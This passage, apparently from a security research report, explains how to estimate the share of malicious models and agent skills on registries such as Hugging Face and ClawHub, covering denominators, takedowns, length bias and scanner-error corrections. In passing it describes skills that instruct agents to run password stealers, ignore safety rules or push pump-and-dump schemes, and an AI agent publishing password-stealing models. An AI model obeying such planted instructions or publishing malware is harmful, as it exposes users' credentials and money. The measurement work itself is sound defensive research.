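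A registry that wants to know what share of all its repositories is malicious should include empty repositories in the denominator. Comparisons between two hubs should exclude them, because one hub may have more abandoned projects. The numerator has to follow the same rule, so anyone who counts Mir2k's 12 empty repositories as malicious must keep the other empty repositories in the denominator.

For Düzgün's five models, the right rate is 1.5 per million for the whole site and 22 per million for people who download only GGUF files. Neither is ideal for comparing attack methods. Düzgün explains that other model formats also use chat templates, so the best denominator for the template attack is the 572,184 templates he examined, which gives 8.7 per million. Adding a program after the weights works in GGUF but not in safetensors, whose loader refuses such files, so the denominator for that attack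 is the 226,310 GGUF repositories. Two of those repositories used it, which gives 8.8 per million.

A denominator can also be too narrow. All five malicious models were advertised as free of safeguards, and Hugging Face had about 6,500 models with tags to that effect in July 2026, so the rate among them would be roughly 770 per million. That may be a useful warning, but someone who picks the group after seeing the cases can make the rate as high as they like. Among Mir2k's non-empty repositories, for example, it is 100%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the group before they scan.

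The denominator should also include only what the researchers examined. Holzbauer and colleagues found 79,735 skills listed on Skills.sh but could retrieve only 55,366 directly. Dividing the malicious skills in the retrieved group by the full listing would understate the rate by 31%, assuming the missing skills were no safer than the rest.

### From uploads to victims

Most uploads reach few users. In Holzbauer and colleagues' Skills.sh data, only 755 of the 62,219 skills (1.2%) had more than 1,000 installs. One malicious upload among those 755 can matter more than dozens among the rest.

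Suppose a registry has 1,000 skills, of which ten have 10,000 installs each and 990 have ten each. If five of the obscure skills are malicious, the malicious share is 0.5% of skills but 0.05% of installs. If one popular skill is malicious instead, the share is 0.1% of skills but 9.1% of installs.

Real cases are just as uneven. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 had over 200,000 downloads. Adding it to Düzgün's five models would raise the number of malicious repositories by a fifth and multiply their total downloads by 83.

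Weighting by downloads is therefore the better way to measure risk to users, but download counts are crude. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the site counts everything one internet address fetches within five minutes as one dataset download. An automated system that fetches a dataset every ten minutes would add 144 downloads a day, while 50 colleagues who share an address and fetch it at the same moment would add one. Requests for only a file's details also count.

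For models, Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* describes a different method, which counts requests for certain files so that a model split into many parts isn't counted many times. According to a reply in the company's forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, copying a whole GGUF repository can still count as several downloads, while a repository without one of the expected files can show zero even though people have downloaded its weights. An attacker's repository may well lack those files. In another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reports that the all-time total for some models fell from one day to the next.

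Skills.sh counts only installs made through its own command-line tool by users who have left usage reporting on. Bots, mirrors and security scanners inflate counts on every kind of registry, and an attacker can also inflate them to make an upload look popular.

Downloads also overstate the harm because many people never trigger the attack. Mir2k's two models had 1,946 downloads. If half were repeats or bots, and one in 50 of the remaining people ran the command the model suggested, there would be about 19 victims. The real shares and the number of infected computers are unknown.

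None of the large counts of models or skills estimates the number of victims. The best evidence comes from individual cases where researchers could trace the stolen data. The malicious models that an AI agent published on 24 November sent the data they stole to Hugging Face, and JFrog found no real victim in it, according to ThreatRoundup. Anthropic likewise counted 15 outside systems that installed its model's PyPI package.

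Some statistics that sound like estimates of victims still count uploads. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 74.8% of malicious PyPI packages reached end users. This is a share of packages, so it would be the same whether each of those packages reached one person or a million.

The table lists a suitable unit and denominator for each of the main questions about malicious uploads.

| Question | Count | Divide by |
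| --- | --- | --- |
| How much work will a registry's reviewers have? | Flagged uploads and new versions, copies included | All uploads and new versions in the same period |
| How likely is a user to install something malicious? | Downloads of malicious artifacts | All downloads of the same kind of artifact |
| How risky is it to load an unfamiliar file? | Malicious artifacts | Artifacts in a format that could carry the attack |
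| How active are attackers? | Campaigns, or accounts if nobody has linked them | Active publishers, or nothing if the total is enough |
| How many people were harmed? | Infected machines or stolen accounts | People who installed the artifact |

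## How do takedowns change the count?

Researchers who crawl a registry can count only the malicious uploads that are still available. Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* instead uses a historical dump of ClawHub and reports 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 that the registry had ever hosted by 3 February 2026, or 1.9%. Only eight of the 76 were still available on 5 February. If ClawHub had removed nothing else, a researcher who crawled it that day and identified the same skills as malicious would have reported 0.2%.

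### Arrivals times lifetime

The number of malicious uploads online at any moment depends on how many arrive and how long each one lasts. Suppose attackers publish the same number every month, and every upload stays online for three months. The ones online today are then those from the last three months, so there are three months' worth of them. If lifetimes differ, the same reasoning works for each group of uploads with the same lifetime, and adding up the groups gives:

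number online = uploads per month × average lifetime in months

Takedowns lower the number of malicious uploads present in a registry at any given time. By Little's law, the average number present equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay up. Suppose a registry receives 100 malicious uploads a month that scanners catch and remove within a day, and ten a month that nobody notices for a year. On average, a count on any given day would include about 120 of the unnoticed uploads and at most three or four of the others, even though scanners catch ten times as many as they miss.

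| | Caught in a day | Unnoticed for a year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads per month | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Uploads per year | 1,200 | 120 | 1,320 |
| Online at any moment | about 3 | 120 | about 123 |

The unnoticed uploads are 9% of what attackers publish but 97% of what a crawler finds.

The formula also gives the upload rate, which is the number online divided by the average lifetime. Düzgün found five malicious models online on 26 November 2026. The table shows how many uploads a year would keep five online, and what share they would be of the 1.15 million model repositories created on Hugging Face in 2025.

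| Average time online | Malicious uploads per year | Per million new repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 days | about 910 | about 800 |
| 1 week | about 260 | about 230 |
| 1 month | about 60 | about 50 |
| 1 year | 5 | 4 |

The five models came from only two accounts, so none of these rows is a good estimate of the real upload rate. A count of five is compatible with rates that differ by a factor of almost 200, and Düzgün's scan alone can't narrow that range.

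The formula gives long-run averages, but attackers publish in bursts, so a single crawl can be far from the average. OpenSourceMalware, a team that tracks malicious packages, found 28 malicious ClawHub skills from 27 to 29 January 2026 and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. A crawl on 2 February could have found hundreds of malicious skills, while one a few weeks later might have found very few.

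Removals can also cause new uploads. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes a malicious skill called `clawhub`, which had 7,743 downloads when a Snyk researcher spotted it on 2 February. ClawHub removed it the next day, and later that day another Snyk researcher found a renamed version from the same attacker. If an attacker replaces every skill that a registry removes, removing skills twice as fast doubles the number of uploads and leaves the number online unchanged.

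In a growing registry, the malicious share of uploads online can fall even if the malicious share of new uploads stays the same. Suppose a registry gains 10,000 harmless uploads a month, which stay online, and ten malicious ones, which are taken down after a month on average. About ten malicious uploads are then online at any time. They make up about 83 per million uploads online after one year and 17 per million after five, while malicious uploads remain about 1,000 per million of new uploads.

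Skill registries grow quickly, so it matters whether the numerator and denominator come from the same time. When Liu and colleagues refreshed their data later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in their January crawl. Dividing their 157 malicious skills by the later total would cut the rate from 0.16% to 0.013%. The 7.7% rate from Koi's February update on ClawHub may have a milder form of this problem, because its 824 malicious skills may include some that ClawHub had already removed, while the denominator counts only skills that were still listed.

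### What survives until the count

The longer an upload stays online, the more likely it is to be there on the day of a crawl. Statisticians call the resulting distortion *length bias*. In the example with 110 malicious uploads a month, the average upload lasts about 34 days, but the average upload that a crawler finds lasts about 350 days in total. A researcher who studied only the uploads found by the crawl would conclude that malicious uploads usually survive for about a year, although 91% are gone within a day.

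Length bias also distorts the mix of attacks, because attacks that are harder to notice tend to stay up longer. Two of the eight skills still on ClawHub when Snyk did its count came from one account and did nothing directly harmful. They inserted hidden characters into everything the agent wrote and tried to get it to ignore its safety rules.

In an analysis covering February to May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One of them, `omnicogg`, has 22 MB of filler in its README file because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog had publicly reported it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. Of two others without a password stealer, one made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a pump-and-dump scheme.

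Most of the malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* relied on a fake prerequisite, but someone who studied only Unit 42's five skills would conclude that financial schemes are a large part of the problem. Unit 42 presents the five as examples of what gets past screening and didn't choose them as a sample. Two of them did use a fake prerequisite, but their publisher had uploaded them only on 17 May, so they hadn't lasted long.

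Length bias can also create a false trend. The malicious models and dataset scripts that Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 had been published between March 2022 and June 2024, with the largest share in the last six months. They took this as a sign that attacks were becoming more frequent or sophisticated. But the same pattern would appear if attackers had published ten malicious files every month and a tenth of those still online had disappeared each month. A crawl would then find about nine files from the latest month and fewer than one from the month two years earlier.

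A real rise is plausible because Hugging Face was growing quickly, but the publication dates of surviving files can't establish it. Zhao and colleagues also note that the account behind goober2, the reverse-shell model JFrog had reported a few months earlier, no longer existed. But their scan covered a copy of Hugging Face that had been running for three months and may have kept some files the site had deleted.

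### Known lifetimes on model hubs and skill registries

No study has measured how long malicious uploads usually last on a model hub or skill registry. In individual cases, they have lasted from hours to years.

| Uploads | Malicious from | Available until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI agent's two password-stealing models, Hugging Face | 24 November 2026 | The same day |
| Mir2k's two GGUF models, Hugging Face | 26 November 2026 | 28 November at the latest |
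| Fake Paperclip skills, Skills.sh | 11 July 2026 | 2 August |
| `omnicogg`, ClawHub | March 2026 or earlier | Mid-May or later |
| Oldest malicious file in Zhao and colleagues' study | March 2022 | About July 2024 or later |

Somebody found and wrote about each of these cases, so they don't give a typical lifetime. Almost any periodic crawl of Hugging Face would have missed the whole campaign that ThreatRoundup describes (first row).

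A malicious repository can reach many people before it is taken down. According to Heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*, the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 reached the top of the trending list within 18 hours and had over 240,000 downloads. Most of its 667 likes came from automated accounts, so the downloads may be inflated as well. HiddenLayer found it still among the top trending repositories on 7 May. Hugging Face then removed it, so a monthly crawl would probably have missed it.

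Removal times can differ greatly between registries, even for the same attacker. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published its skills on Skills.sh under a lookalike name. The attacker also uploaded two password-stealing packages to PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Researchers discovered one within two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed on Skills.sh for 22 days and appeared on its trending list. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub removed everything within 12 hours of Zenity's report, so most of the difference came from how long detection took.

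PyPI recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, 13 days after researchers found the first package. These may have come from mirrors and automated tools, as downloads of removed packages often do.

Liu and colleagues describe a window of about three months in which the malicious skills they later confirmed went undetected. That is roughly how long the registries had existed. By the time they submitted their paper, 147 of the 157 skills were gone, and the registries later removed or delisted the other ten.

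### What the registries disclose

Hugging Face and ClawHub could answer most of these questions by publishing what they remove, when, and why. Their moderation pages describe the process but give no totals. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, anyone can report a repository as an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other", which opens a public discussion. There is no separate category for malware. Researchers could collect these discussions as dated reports, but may need to save them before Hugging Face removes the repository. The company's content policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, makes malicious code "subject to immediate action".

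OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub moderators can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a skill's listing, and that they lift a hold when they confirm a false alarm. Users can report skills for misleading descriptions, impersonation or trademark misuse as well as malware. A researcher who finds a skill missing can't tell which of these happened or whether it will come back.

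EU law may provide better data on why uploads are removed. According to the European Commission, every hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content must give that user a specific reason, citing a law or its own terms. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database that anyone can search and download. The Commission counted about 3.7 billion statements there over six months. If a model hub or skill registry files its removals there, researchers could look up the reasons instead of guessing.

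Services must also publish moderation figures at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), the first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. Yearly totals would help estimate incidence, but a database entry for each removal would be more useful because each entry is dated.

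### Removals that have nothing to do with malware

Researchers can also overcount by assuming that every missing upload was malicious. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) covered 52,227 model repositories. During the study, 95 of them (0.18%) became inaccessible, possibly because their owners had deleted or renamed them. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, about seven of the 52,227 would have been malicious. Counting all 95 as malware takedowns would inflate the rate at least 14-fold.

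Skills go missing far more often. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills, about a fifth of all the listings on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, were no longer in the GitHub repositories that the listings pointed to, mainly because authors had reorganised their projects. In addition, 188 repositories had become private or required a login. On ClawHub, which hosts the files itself, the researchers retrieved every skill they had listed.

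Most of the missing skills were probably harmless. But if one in a hundred disappeared because it was malware, that would be 218 malicious skills, about five times the 42 that the study's results imply among the skills it retrieved. Ignoring missing skills may therefore leave out most of the malicious ones, but counting them all as malicious would give an implausible rate of 19%.

Copyright claims can also remove many projects at once. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* reports that 18,472 projects came down after copyright notices in the first half of 2024, up from 6,358 in the previous six months. The number of notices barely changed, and GitHub attributes most of the increase to a single takedown. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face also disables models and datasets after valid copyright notices, and uploaders can contest them.

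Account bans create a similar problem on ClawHub. According to the registry's instructions for moderators, which Tessl republishes, lifting a ban restores the skills it hid. A ban can therefore hide an account's harmless skills along with the one that caused the ban, and a skill missing from one crawl can reappear in the next.

### Uploads that turn malicious later

An upload can pass a scan because it was harmless when it was scanned. The fake Paperclip skills appeared on Skills.sh on 5 July as exact copies of the real ones. The next day, the attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the same GitHub repository. On 11 July, the attacker edited the skills to include setup instructions that told agents to download and run a password stealer.

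A researcher who scanned only the skill folders on 8 July would have correctly found them clean, but scanning the whole repository could have revealed malicious code. By 20 July, either method would have shown that the skills were malicious. Using the listing date as the start of the attack would place it six days too early. The family's 1.7 million installs also include some of harmless copies, since one skill already had 2,264 installs on 5 July, before the skills became malicious.

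The two models whose templates Mir2k rewrote on 26 November raise the same difficulty. The older model lasted up to six days after its upload on 22 November, but up to two days after it began urging users to run the program.

A crawl that saves only the latest version can also miss an attack. An attacker could publish malicious instructions for a week, collect passwords, and then restore the harmless version, so later scans of the skill would find nothing wrong. To avoid this, researchers can save the date and verdict of each version and count an upload as malicious only for the days when its current version was malicious. These records also give them the right starting date for measuring the malicious upload's lifetime.

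### How to count uploads that have gone

The most direct remedy is to collect every new upload soon after it appears. With a crawl at regular intervals, the chance of catching a short-lived upload is its lifetime divided by the interval. In the example with 1,200 malicious uploads a year that each last a day, a monthly crawl would catch about 40 of them, a weekly one about 170, and a daily one nearly all. A daily crawl would still catch only about one in 12 uploads that last two hours, so following a live feed of new uploads would be better if the registry offers one.

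Hugging Face gained about 3,100 model repositories a day in 2025. Researchers can skip the weights, but they need to refetch the small files, such as scripts and chat templates, whenever a repository changes. Otherwise, they would miss an attack like Mir2k's.

For each version, a researcher should record a hash, the time of collection and, if the upload later disappears, the stated reason. The hash can identify a removed file that turns up elsewhere, as happened when timdedid's model appeared on Ollama. The reason helps separate malware takedowns from copyright claims and deletions by the owner.

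Mirrors help only if they copied a file before its removal, so they have the same gaps as a crawl at the same interval. VirusTotal may be a better source for files removed from Hugging Face. HiddenLayer studied repositories linked to the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and found that Hugging Face had sent all the files in those repositories to VirusTotal for scanning, where researchers with a subscription can still get them.

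Even with frequent crawls, researchers won't know the full lifetime of every upload. Some will still be online when the study ends, and leaving them out would make lifetimes look too short. Others were already online when it began, and including them without adjustment would make lifetimes look too long. A *survival curve*, which gives the share of uploads still online at each age, can account for both. Uploads still online at the end count until the last day of the study. Those already online at the start count only from the age at which researchers began watching them, which is called *late entry* or left truncation.

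Suppose ten malicious uploads arrive on the day researchers start watching a registry, and the registry removes eight of them within a day. Another ten are already 100 days old. Pooling all 20 gives an estimate that 60% (12 of 20) survive their first day. This is too high, because the researchers would never have seen the older ten if the registry had removed them on their first day. A late-entry analysis leaves those ten out of the first-day estimate, which falls to 20% (two of ten).

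The old uploads are useful for estimating later removals. Nine of the ten that had reached 100 days were still online at 130 days. But the researchers did not observe any upload between the ages of 30 and 100 days, so they can't tell how many would have disappeared in that period. To find out, they would need a longer study or uploads of more varied ages.

Public archives of removed malware avoid some of these problems because they keep the samples after the registry deletes them. For example, Zhao and colleagues published the malicious files they found. But archives include only the uploads that someone discovers, so large, repetitive campaigns are overrepresented, as in *MalSkillBench*.

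A crawl tends to have the opposite bias, towards uploads nobody has discovered. Researchers can compare the two sources to see which attacks registries remove quickly, but adding them together wouldn't give a representative sample and would count some uploads twice.

Liu and colleagues publish their labels openly but release the full malicious skills only to people who state their institution and purpose and agree not to share them. This restriction makes it harder for attackers to reuse the skills, but it also means fewer people can check the labels once the originals are no longer online.

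## How can a true rate be estimated from imperfect detection?

Registries are too large to review by hand, so researchers use a scanner and correct for its mistakes. If they know how often it misses malicious uploads and how often it flags harmless ones, they can use a short formula to estimate the share of uploads that are malicious from the share that it flags. With the published accuracy figures for skill scanners, the formula can give impossible answers, such as a negative number of malicious skills. Reviewing random samples by hand is more reliable, but it takes more reviews than most studies have done.

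### Precision when malicious uploads are rare

Suppose 0.1% of uploads are malicious, and a scanner has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 uploads, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*. Harmless uploads outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so a false-positive rate of just 1% produces about 11 false flags for every correct one.

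Medical researchers have the same problem when they screen people for a rare disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula:

precision = (recall × true rate) ÷ (recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The table applies it to the same scanner on registries with different shares of malicious uploads.

| Truly malicious | Flagged | Precision |
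| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

Better recall doesn't raise precision much. At a true rate of 0.1%, a scanner that caught every malicious upload would still have a precision of only 9%. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than one in 1,100 harmless uploads.

This usually doesn't show up in tests of scanners, because about half of the samples are malicious. Guo, Jia and colleagues ran skill scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The table shows four of their results, with the precision each scanner would have if only 0.1% of skills were malicious.

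| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 0.1% malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 80.5% | 0.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 84.6% | 0.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 18% |

VirusTotal's 18% precision is probably an overestimate. The 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so the screening had probably already removed many of its false positives. In the data that Koc and colleagues released, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills ClawHub rated clean. With a false-positive rate of 4.4%, its precision would be about 0.5%.

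### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The standard way to correct for a test's mistakes comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and worked out the adjustment. For a scanner, the derivation takes three steps:

1. Flags come from malicious and harmless uploads, so flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).
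2. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives flag rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (recall + specificity − 1).
3. Solving for the true rate gives true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1).

Since the false-positive rate is one minus specificity, this is the same as:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the first example, the flag rate is 1.089%, so the formula gives (1.089 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If researchers assumed a false-positive rate of 0.9% instead of 1%, they would estimate that 0.21% of uploads were malicious, about twice the true rate. If they assumed 1.1%, the estimate would be negative. An error in recall matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 0.11%.

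*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Of 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a negative result to 96.9% of people without HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated share with HIV to 2.4%.

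However, that estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the uncertainty comes from the earlier study's small sample of people without HIV, which had only 32 people, one of whom tested positive. Malicious uploads are usually rarer than HIV was among these participants, so researchers need to know a scanner's false-positive rate even more precisely.

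Edwards and colleagues also explain that an estimate below 0% or above 100% means at least one of the inputs is wrong for that registry, because no true rate could have produced the observed flag rate with the assumed recall and false-positive rate.

### One scanner and five estimates for ClawHub

Holzbauer and colleagues ran Cisco's Skill Scanner on ClawHub around March 2026, and it marked 2,804 of 16,745 skills (16.74%) as failing. Correcting this rate for detection errors requires the recall and false-positive rate, which three benchmarks from 2026 report.

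The smallest is by Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. They used 560 skills to choose how many alerts should count as a flag, and settled on one for Cisco's scanner. They then tested the scanners on another 140 skills, 80 malicious and 60 harmless.

The second is Guo, Jia and colleagues' *MalSkillBench*, which has only 703 malicious skills from real registries. A language model whose refusals had been removed generated another 3,214 by inserting known attacks into copies of ordinary skills. The researchers kept only those that carried out the intended attack when an agent ran them in an isolated container. The remaining 27 came from the test files of existing scanners.

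Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public collections of skills in *MaliciousSkillBench*. They removed duplicates and 34 skills labelled malicious in some collections and harmless in others, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They tested the scanners on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from three of the collections.

The table shows what the correction gives for ClawHub with each set of accuracy figures.

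| Accuracy figures from | Scanner setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Estimated malicious share of ClawHub |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert counts | 91% | 55% | −106% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | With a language model | 85% | 67% | −272% |
| Guo, Jia and colleagues | Fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 27.5% |
| Guo, Jia and colleagues | With a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | −35% |
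| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Only high or critical alerts count | 2.5% | 1.1% | about 1,100% |

Three of the estimates are negative because the scanner flagged a smaller share of ClawHub than its supposed false-positive rate. The last estimate is above 100% because the scanner flagged a larger share than its supposed recall. The 27.5% estimate is possible but hardly believable, because it would mean about 4,600 malicious skills, and the MalSkills researchers confirmed 230 in a larger ClawHub collection from about the same time. An estimate between 0% and 100% can therefore still be badly wrong, and with other settings nobody would have noticed the error.

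### Why the benchmark figures don't transfer

Some of the gap comes from how the studies used the scanners. Wang, Liu and colleagues counted only high or critical alerts and gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, without its scripts. Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert. In their test, Cisco's scanner raised a median of one alert per skill for malicious and harmless skills alike, so counting any alert was bound to flag many of both.

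NVIDIA's SkillSpector shows how much a scanner's settings can matter. With its language model switched off, it flagged 0.55% of the harmless skills in *MaliciousSkillBench* and none of the malicious ones. On ClawHub, where it uses a language model and any suspicious rating counts as a flag, it flagged 48.7% of all skills. Because the settings differ, the error rates from *MaliciousSkillBench* can't be used to correct the ClawHub figure.

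The harmless samples also differ. Truong-Le and colleagues took two thirds of their harmless samples at random from a curated list on GitHub, and nobody checked those skills individually. Wang, Liu and colleagues excluded Guo, Jia and colleagues' 4,000 popular skills from their main set because they wanted stronger evidence that a skill was harmless. Popular, curated and ordinary skills may trigger a scanner at different rates, and the correction needs the rate for the registry being studied. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* makes this a condition of using the method.

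Wang, Liu and colleagues measured how much a detector's accuracy can change when the samples change. They trained a simple classifier to judge whether a skill is malicious from the words in its instructions. When the training and test skills came from the same collections, it flagged 9.4% of the harmless skills. On collections it had not seen, it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones (340 of 545).

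Suppose a registry has no malicious skills and its harmless skills resemble the unfamiliar ones. This classifier would flag 62.4% of the registry, and a correction using the first false-positive rate would put the malicious share at about 61%.

Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Truong-Le and colleagues also built their own detector, which combines fixed rules, a test run and a language model's judgement. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and flagged only five of the 60 harmless ones, the best balance in their comparison. But with so few harmless skills, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 18%, a range much wider than most estimates of the malicious share of a registry.

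Testing Cisco's scanner on ClawHub itself would avoid the problem of unfamiliar samples, but it would take an impractical number of reviews. Suppose the scanner catches 91% of malicious skills. To produce the observed flag rate, its false-positive rate would have to be 16.3% if 0.61% of ClawHub were malicious, as MalSkills found, and 16.7% if none were. These rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points. Measuring the false-positive rate even to within half a point would take a sample of about 21,000 harmless skills, and Holzbauer and colleagues found only 16,755 skills on the whole registry.

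A flag rate can still set an upper limit on the true rate. Even if every flag were correct, a recall of 91% would imply that at most 18% of ClawHub was malicious. But that limit is too high to be of much use for a registry where reviewers found less than 1% to be malicious.

### Reviewing a sample of flagged and unflagged uploads

Researchers can avoid the false-positive rate by reviewing what the scanner flagged. If they review all the flagged uploads, or a random sample of them, they can measure precision directly:

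true rate = flag rate × precision ÷ recall

In the MalSkills study, reviewers confirmed 400 of 620 flagged skills as malicious, and the detector had caught 92 of 100 known malicious skills. Dividing 400 by 0.92 gives an estimate of 435 malicious skills, or 0.29% of the 150,108 skills. Even if the detector catches only half of the malicious skills, the estimate rises only to 800, or 0.53%.

The remaining difficulty is measuring recall, which depends on the malicious uploads that the scanner missed. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually do the confirming test only on people with at least one positive result. To find out what a scanner missed, someone has to review a random sample of the uploads it didn't flag.

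Statisticians call groups such as flagged and unflagged uploads *strata*. A two-stage audit works as follows:

1. Run the scanner on everything and divide the uploads into strata by result.
2. Draw a random sample from each stratum and review it.
3. Multiply the malicious share of each sample by the size of its stratum.
4. Add up the results and divide by the number of uploads.

The table shows how this might look for ClawHub. The stratum sizes come from Koc and colleagues' May 2026 snapshot, but the review results are invented.

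| Stratum | Skills | Reviewed | Found malicious | Estimated malicious in the stratum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated malicious by ClawHub | 206 | 206 | 180 | 180 |
| Others flagged by at least one scanner | 35,444 | 1,000 | 3 | 106 |
| Others that no scanner flagged | 31,803 | 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| Total | 67,453 | 2,206 | 184 | 318 |

An estimated 318 skills in the registry, or 0.47%, are malicious, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.8%. Reviewers found 184 malicious skills among the 2,206 they read. That 8.3% rate is about 18 times the registry estimate because they read every skill in the worst stratum and only about 3% of the others.

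Liu and colleagues came close to doing such an audit. Their review of rejected candidates implies that about 235 of the skills that matched a suspicious pattern were malicious. They also drew the 150 harmless skills in their accuracy test at random from the 94,093 that matched no pattern, but they didn't use this sample to estimate how many malicious skills the patterns had missed.

A stratum can contain many malicious skills even if a sample from it contains none. If a share p of the stratum is malicious, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the malicious share after n clean reviews. The limit is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. The table applies it to the 94,093 skills.

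| Clean reviews | Upper limit on the malicious share | Malicious skills that could remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 2% | 1,880 |
| 300 | 1% | 940 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 94 |

With 150 clean reviews, Liu and colleagues' data are compatible with anywhere from about 235 malicious skills to about 2,100, or just over 2% of their collection. The high end is plausible because the published detection software caught only nine of 100 malicious ClawHub skills when the MalSkills researchers reran it. If it caught the same share in the original collection, that collection contained about 1,700 malicious skills.

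The result of the 150 reviews is also uncertain because Liu and colleagues replaced 12 disputed skills, so they looked at about 162 in total. If one of the 12 was malicious, the estimate for the stratum would be about 580 skills, more than twice the 235. The sample can't support even the upper limit of 1,880 unless someone settles those 12 cases.

Reviewers' mistakes matter more in a stratum this large. In a sample of 300, each skill represents 314 skills, so one harmless skill wrongly called malicious would add 314 to the estimate. Any skill in the unflagged sample that reviewers call malicious therefore deserves extra checks, such as a test run and a third opinion.

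Manual review is also slow. If two people each spent ten minutes on every skill, 3,000 skills would take 1,000 hours. Researchers can get more from the same hours by running a second detector on the unflagged uploads and sampling more heavily from those it flags. For skills, one detector could check code and the other could check instructions. The upper limit on the malicious rate among uploads that neither detector flags would still depend on how many of them were reviewed and found clean, but that group would be smaller.

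### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. Researchers can apply this method, called *capture-recapture*, to malicious uploads by treating two detectors as two catches:

total = (number found by the first × number found by the second) ÷ number found by both

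Suppose one detector finds 80 malicious uploads, another finds 50, and 40 of those uploads are found by both. The first detector found 40 of the second's 50, so its recall appears to be 80%, which would put the total at about 100 (80 / 0.8). Together the detectors found 90, so both missed about ten.

The method assumes that each list contains only malicious uploads, that both detectors examined the same uploads at the same time, and that one detector catching an upload doesn't change the chance that the other catches it. Scanner flags violate the first assumption because they include so many uploads that aren't malicious that the resulting estimate is useless.

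In Koc and colleagues' snapshot of ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and static analysis flagged 4,434, with 586 flagged by both. The formula gives 5,225 × 4,434 ÷ 586, or about 39,500 malicious skills. That would be 59% of the registry, although ClawHub rated only 206 skills malicious. Using SkillSpector with either of the other scanners gives about 41,500 or 52,200. The rough agreement among the three results does not confirm them, because the same mistake produces all three.

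Two scanners rarely make the same false alarms, so false alarms lengthen both lists without adding much to the overlap. If the two scanners had flagged skills at random, they would have shared about 344, and the formula would have given 67,453, the size of the registry. The real overlap was only a little larger, so the estimate depends more on how many skills ClawHub has than on how many are malicious.

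Using only the 206 skills rated malicious produces the opposite error. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them and static analysis flagged 26, and Koc and colleagues' figures imply that both flagged 22. The formula gives a total of 177, which is fewer than the 206 already known. The two scanners overlapped slightly more than independent scanners would, and both could easily miss the same skills.

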